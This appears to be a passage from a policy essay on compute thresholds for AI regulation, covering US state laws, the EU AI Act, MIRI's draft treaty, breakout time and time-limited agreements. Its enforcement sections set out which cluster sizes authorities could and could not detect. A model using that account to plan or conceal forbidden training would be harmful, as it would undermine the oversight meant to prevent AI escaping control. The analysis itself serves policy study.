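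Specialised biological models that could help someone make a weapon might never reach a threshold that rises with the frontier. AlphaFold, a comparable tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10^20 FLOP to train, according to Pilz and colleagues. That is a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same year.

Pilz and colleagues accept that monitoring the leading companies would not be enough if AI became uncontrollable. Even if all of those companies recognised the danger and chose not to release such a model, others would eventually be able to train one. Heim and Pilz argue that regulating the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks "at least for a time", and that governments should prepare ways to restrict access to compute in case no defence works. This is a good argument for starting with frontier developers, but not for ignoring smaller developers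 once they can reach a dangerous capability that society still has no defence against.

### Revenue and spending tests

Three US states combine a compute threshold with a test of the developer's size. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to "frontier developers", which train models with more than 10^26 operations. They impose additional duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

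SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), places extra duties on "large" frontier developers, those that meet its revenue test. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, release summaries of their risk assessments and report to the state on risks from using their models internally.

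The revenue test would protect hobbyists from these heavier duties however low the compute threshold fell, but not from the lighter ones. If California cut the threshold to 10^20 FLOP, someone who trained a general-purpose model on a home graphics card for a week would become a frontier developer. The facts they would have to disclose are much the same as what people already put on an open model's download page. Reporting incidents would be harder, since the developer might never hear what happened to copies on other people's computers. Under Anthropic's framework, the same person would have no duties, because it covers only developers who meet both the compute and the financial conditions.

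New York's RAISE Act, as first signed in 2025, used a spending test. According to JD Supra, it defined a large developer as one that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It excluded accredited colleges doing academic research. The act also covered smaller models distilled from larger ones if the compute cost more than $5 million.

The distillation rule addressed one of the main ways small models gain advanced abilities. At MIRI's estimate of about $1 million for 10^24 FLOP, $5 million buys about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of the ordinary threshold. A hobbyist's distillation run of 5 × 10^21 FLOP would still have fallen well below the limit, at a cost of about $5,000. But a limit in dollars becomes weaker as chips and methods improve. If chips deliver 1.4 times as many operations per dollar each year and g is 3, a developer can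 achieve about four times as much each year without exceeding the limit.

In 2026, New York replaced its spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, which reduced the number of companies with additional duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amending bill's definition of a frontier model no longer mentions distillation (New York State Senate, 2026). The amended law also excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

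Illinois kept the same basic test but added duties. SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, requires a yearly audit by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Its definitions and thresholds closely follow those of the other two states, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a developer's models are. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would escape California's heavier duties, though Anthropic's proposal would cover it through a spending condition. California also counts revenue from every part of a business, so a retailer that trained one model above 10^26 operations would count as large, while Anthropic's proposal would count only revenue from AI. These flaws seem tolerable in a disclosure law,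 where a size test mainly serves to spare developers paperwork they cannot handle. They would be much more serious in a ban, because a superintelligence built by a company without revenue would be just as dangerous.

### How existing laws can change

The European Commission can amend the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. Article 51(3) of the AI Act, which grants this power, requires the Commission to keep the thresholds in line with the state of the art, which suggests raising them as the largest models grow. But it also lists algorithmic improvements as a reason to amend them, which suggests lowering them.

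The Commission can also classify an individual model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold. European law can therefore cover a very capable small model without a lower compute threshold. However, under the Act, these capabilities are measured against those of the most advanced models, so a small model might not qualify if its dangerous ability is one that leading models had years earlier.

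When the Commission raised the figure for general-purpose models to 10^23 FLOP in 2025, it changed only its non-binding guidelines and left the 10^25 threshold as it was.

California's process is slower. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the main definitions, but the final law leaves that to the Legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

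The law directs the Department to keep the definition of a frontier model focused on models "at the frontier" of AI development, so its review has to compare models with the current leaders. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites a projection that the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will grow from a handful today to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of these would be well behind the leaders, which would give the Department a reason to recommend a higher threshold.

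The Department must also favour definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know before training whether the law will apply to them. Compute and revenue meet these requirements much better than a capability test. New York's review is more open-ended. From 2028, a state office must publish a yearly report that includes any recommended changes to the RAISE Act, but the section requiring the report does not specify whether the thresholds should rise or fall.

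A frontier-relative law could miss models from smaller companies or models behind the frontier. California's legislators recognised in the findings at the start of SB 53 that such models may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need additional legislation.

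## Enforcing a limit that ordinary computers can reach

A limit on training compute only works if governments can find the people who exceed it. Finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP in 30 days would take about 39,000 H100 chips, if each performs 990 trillion operations a second. They would cost more than $1 billion at MIRI's 2025 estimate of $500,000 for 16. In the same time, a run of 10^24 would take 390 H100s, a run of 10^22 would take four, and a run of 5 × 10^20 would take one gaming card. As the limit falls, governments have to look for smaller machines, and for many more of them.

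### From data centres to gaming cards

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents under inspection. Large data centres could stay where they are. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely. The table gives MIRI's estimates of how fast clusters of different sizes could reach the proposal's two main thresholds, and when authorities would have registered those clusters.

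| H100s in the cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 seconds | 2.8 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

The largest clusters are hard to hide. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts. Satellites can detect the substations, power lines and waste heat of a site that size. Inspectors could also visit aluminium smelters and desalination plants, which use enough electricity to mask a data centre's consumption. MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s.

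Satellites help much less with clusters of 1,000 chips, and authorities would depend more on sales records, compulsory reports and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. For clusters of 16 to 100 chips, MIRI also rates sting operations, black-market monitoring and payments to owners who hand in their chips as very useful.

Authorities may have to investigate a great many people. MIRI estimates that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, enough for roughly 6,000 to 60,000 clusters of 16. Its draft also lets foreign inspectors make surprise visits to suspicious sites, but only 20 times a year in each country, and only if the United States and China both agree. That might be enough to check on a few suspected government projects, but each country's own police would have to do almost all of the searching for small clusters.

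The draft's legal text gives governments 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above the line, but its appendix allows two years for the smallest clusters. In its explanation of the thresholds, MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable". MIRI relies partly on such a cluster being slow, since someone would have to hide it for two years to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP and might be caught in that time.

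Lowering the limit removes this protection. If governments lowered the ban's threshold to 10^22 FLOP because training methods had become a hundred times more efficient, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could exceed it in a week. To make a violation take two years again, governments would have to monitor anything above 0.16 of an H100, which is less than one gaming card. In its draft, MIRI considers lowering the cluster limit to eight H100s if necessary, but does not expect authorities ever to register single chips.

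A ban on home training could have some effect even if violations couldn't be detected. Universities, companies and most hobbyists would obey it, and websites would stop hosting the resulting models. But the people who obeyed would mostly be those least likely to do anything dangerous.

### If 10^20 FLOP were enough

The reader who told MIRI that 10^20 FLOP might be enough to train a superintelligence wanted a plan that would not depend on enforcing so low a limit. That is reasonable even if 10^20 FLOP is far too low for today's methods, because a constant-capability threshold that started at 10^24 would fall to 10^20 after 8.4 years at g = 3, or four years at g = 10.

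Enforcement would work badly at that level, as a rough calculation shows. Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025. Suppose governments screened every user's computer and caught every violator, but also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand. If eight users were training something forbidden, police would have to investigate about 8,000 innocent people to find them. A more accurate test would reduce that number, but false alarms would be hard to avoid because people also run graphics cards for days to play games, render films and train harmless models.

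The objection does less damage to MIRI's plan if the 10^20 run would need a discovery that nobody has made, because restrictions on research might prevent or delay the run. If published methods are already good enough and people just haven't combined them correctly, neither a research ban nor a compute limit offers much protection, so MIRI's plan depends on this not being the case.

### Putting pressure on research

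A participant in a LessWrong discussion about controlling AI argues that governments could prevent dangerous home training for decades without watching everyone. If governments saw that better algorithms or chips were about to make it possible, they could halt further improvements. For example, police would visit someone who tried to publish a way to double training efficiency. The participant is about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, because independent researchers would make slow progress, and expects social stigma to provide much of the deterrence, as it does with nuclear weapons.

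Others in the discussion doubt the nuclear comparison. Researchers have studied enriching uranium with lasers since the 1970s, and one participant believes this kind of basic research is legal everywhere, even though it might one day make enrichment cheap and hard to detect. Governments seem to step in only when someone is building a working system. Many more people would also want to improve AI in their spare time than would want to improve nuclear weapons, and some useful AI experiments need little compute.

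The first participant thinks surveillance would not become the only option for more than a century. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would stay beyond the reach of home computers for 100 years only if the combined gains from training efficiency and faster home hardware stayed below about 8% a year. A critic expects that, without controls on this progress, people will be able to train models better than today's on machines much smaller than a data centre within 10 to 15 years. The two forecasts are compatible, because the first assumes that governments can nearly stop progress and the second assumes that they do not. Legal pressure would probably slow work that needs large teams and budgets, but it seems unlikely to hold all progress below 8% a year for a century.

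The participant also suggests making chips that cost more than $1,000 run only programs with an approved digital signature. Phones and games consoles already work this way, so most owners might hardly notice. But people who dislike those restrictions can currently buy an ordinary computer instead, and a legal requirement would remove that choice for powerful chips. Someone would also have to decide which programs to approve. A student who writes a small training program for a class would need a permit or an exemption, and the exemption would have to distinguish that program from a dangerous one.

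Such controls might also arrive too late. MIRI's draft cites an estimate of two to five years to develop chip controls that could resist a determined government, and adds one or two years for fitting them to existing chips. At g = 10, a limit that started at 10^24 would reach home computers in a little over three years. Gaming cards already in people's homes would be the hardest to convert, since their owners could decline to update them.

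### Leaving time to catch a violator

A proposal published in September 2026 bases the limit on "breakout time", which is how long a violator would need to reach a dangerous capability. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from a bomb. The proposal aims to set the AI limit so that a skilled, well-funded team would need two to three years to get from what is permitted to an AI that can improve itself without human help or enable attacks with biological weapons. This estimate could easily be wrong, so the aim is for a margin estimated at three years to be at least one year in practice.

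The proposal's main argument for a wide margin is that AI speeds up AI research. A team that starts with a better model will improve it faster, so the last fifth of the way to a dangerous capability may take much less time than the fifth before it. A model that is harmless in itself could therefore still be too advanced to permit.

Efficiency gains shrink the margin as well. Suppose a dangerous model would take D FLOP with the methods available when the agreement starts, and a violator can perform R FLOP a year. After t years, the training run would take

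B(t) = D / (R × g^t)

years. If this margin is three years at the start, it shrinks as follows.

| g | Margin after 1 year | Margin after 2 years | Time until only 1 year is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 2.4 years | 1.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 3 | 1 year | 4 months | 1 year |
| 10 | 3.6 months | 11 days | 5.7 months |
| 20 | 1.8 months | 2.7 days | 4.4 months |

The shortest times are too pessimistic, because a violator also has to recruit people, collect data and fix mistakes, and better algorithms don't speed up all of that. Even so, a breakout rule would still need a limit that falls over time. To keep the margin at three years, governments would have to divide R, the compute a violator can get, by g every year. If they reviewed it once a year, a three-year margin would stay above one year only if g were 3 or less.

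In the proposal, a ban on efficiency research is expected to keep g low, and sudden leaks are the greater concern. A leaked method that made training 20% more efficient would shorten three years to two and a half. A method as important as the transformer, which Ho and colleagues estimated gave a 7.2-fold saving, would shorten three years to five months. The overseeing authority could respond by ordering companies to delete their best permitted model and return to an earlier one, or by reducing how much compute any organisation may hold. Ordering deletion is harsher than MIRI's plan, which lets people keep using existing models.

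The proposal estimates that the best open models are six to eight months behind the best closed ones, and that self-improving AI is one to two years away at current rates. Because nobody can recall open weights, deleting every closed model would add only six to eight months. Any further delay would have to come from holding back chips or research. If someone released a more powerful open model, the proposal would lower the compute limit for everyone, which would bring the restrictions closer to small laboratories and eventually to homes.

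A government could also break an agreement openly, and searching for hidden chips would not help because everyone would know where its chips were. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months. After a year of progress at g = 10, it could train an equally capable model in 12 days. MIRI accepts this risk in its draft so that people can keep using existing AI. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might lengthen the breakout time to a decade or more, but MIRI thinks inspections and the threat of force would be enough. Its draft allows countries to sabotage or bomb a violator's data centres as a last resort. That threat may deter attempts to build a large data centre, but it would not stop someone from training a model on a gaming card.

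### Civil liberties and the time to adapt

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the machine learning teaching group fast.ai, objected to licensing before most of these plans appeared. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), he argues that strict licensing and surveillance would probably be ineffective or make matters worse by concentrating power unsustainably, and might reverse some of the social gains of the Enlightenment. He prefers openness, humility and wide consultation, with rules that change as people learn more about the technology.

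Howard's objections are stronger when the limit is lower. A rule at 10^26 FLOP restricts a few rich companies, and inspecting them hardly seems to threaten ordinary people's freedom, but a rule at 10^21 gives officials a reason to look inside private computers while large institutions keep whatever the law exempts. The concern about power applies especially to licensing and to plans such as Miotti's, which would let one international laboratory do work forbidden to everyone else. The concern is weaker for a ban that also binds governments and armies, though inspectors would still have access that nobody else had.

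MIRI replies that an unregulated race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more, though it agrees that monitoring home computers is wrong. It adds that governments already inspect dangerous industries closely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. This is a good precedent for data centres, which are also large and owned by companies, but it does not show that governments could monitor millions of homes without abuse. Joint US-Chinese control of the inspectors would do little to protect citizens of either country from their own police.

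Howard describes a delicate balance between defending society and "empowering society to defend itself". The second aim suggests using a limit to gain time for building defences, without expecting the limit to work forever. Suppose governments lower a ban from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP and stop there because they cannot enforce a lower limit. A capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today would become legal to train once methods were a hundred times more efficient. By then, software companies would need to have fixed the flaws that such a model could exploit, and DNA suppliers would need to have started screening their orders. Setting a floor makes this deadline explicit and spares the police from searching for smaller training runs that they would probably fail to find.

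MIRI doubts that defences would be ready for everything. Some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker because attacks are cheap and protection is extremely difficult. Even where defenders eventually win, AI may be able to attack systems before anyone has secured them. Superintelligence might also produce weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody has thought of. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* calls it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology would be both catastrophic and too hard to defend against.

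That reply is persuasive about superintelligence, since people would struggle to prepare for an opponent that can outthink them, but less so about a model that is merely good at hacking, where defenders know roughly what to fix. MIRI's own plan would also use a halt to protect critical infrastructure. The disagreement is about what has to be ready before the limit stops working. Better defences might be enough for most misuse, but superintelligence would require a reliable way to make such systems safe, and nobody knows how long that would take.

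### Agreements that end

A falling limit may eventually become unenforceable, so governments could try to end the agreement before then. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a compute limit that lasts five years. During that time, a new international organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limit, covering AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. Member states would raise the limit in steps once the conditions were met. If they could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the limit by two years or let the agreement end.

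Finke acknowledges that a compute limit alone would not stop AI from improving. Under a fixed limit of 10^24 FLOP, a training run after five years would match a run of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP at the start if efficiency tripled each year (g = 3), or 10^29 FLOP if it grew tenfold each year (g = 10). A research ban that kept g to 1.25 would reduce the five-year gain to about threefold. Without a research ban, a short agreement could therefore fail well before it expired, unless governments lowered the limit along the way.

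If they did lower it, five years might be short enough to keep the limit above what home computers can reach. A constant-capability threshold that started at 10^24 would still be above 5 × 10^20 after five years if g were below about 4.6, or after seven years if g were below 3. It would stay above 10^22 for five years only if g were below 2.5. At the central estimate of 10, it would fall to 10^19 in five years, an amount of computation that a gaming card can perform in 14 hours. So an end date avoids the problem only if progress is slow or governments manage to slow it.

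An end date also creates problems. Finke warns that developers who expect the agreement to lapse could spend its last years preparing to expand, and that interest groups could concentrate their lobbying on the renewal vote. Raising the limit in steps would reduce any sudden jump in capability at the end, but only if the member states had agreed on the conditions by then. If they were deadlocked, letting the limit expire might be easiest, whether or not AI had become safer.

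Finke rates a fixed time limit low for accuracy, meaning that its expiry is weak evidence of whether the risks have been dealt with. Conditions based on progress in safety research and society's preparedness score higher, but are harder to verify and have little precedent. None of the treaties in Finke's survey, which include the main nuclear agreements and the Paris Agreement on climate change, lists specific achievements that would end it. Most only set rules for countries that want to leave.

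MIRI's draft agreement has no end date. MIRI accepts that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but argues that it might not be enough and that governments should prepare for a much longer one. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in solving safety problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Leaving the end date open avoids a deadline that arrives before the research is finished, but governments must then enforce the limit for as long as the research takes. The longer that is, the more likely a falling limit is to cover computers in people's homes.

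Countries can leave a permanent treaty too, as the United States did when it withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Finke would let a country leave an AI agreement if extraordinary events justified it, with four months' notice because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Members could then respond if a country outside the agreement started to catch up. MIRI would require 12 months' notice, during which the departing country would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters. Other countries could still attack its facilities if it later tried to build superintelligence. MIRI's terms offer more protection if a large country leaves, but neither proposal deals with small machines in the departing country, which could keep running better methods after the inspectors had gone.
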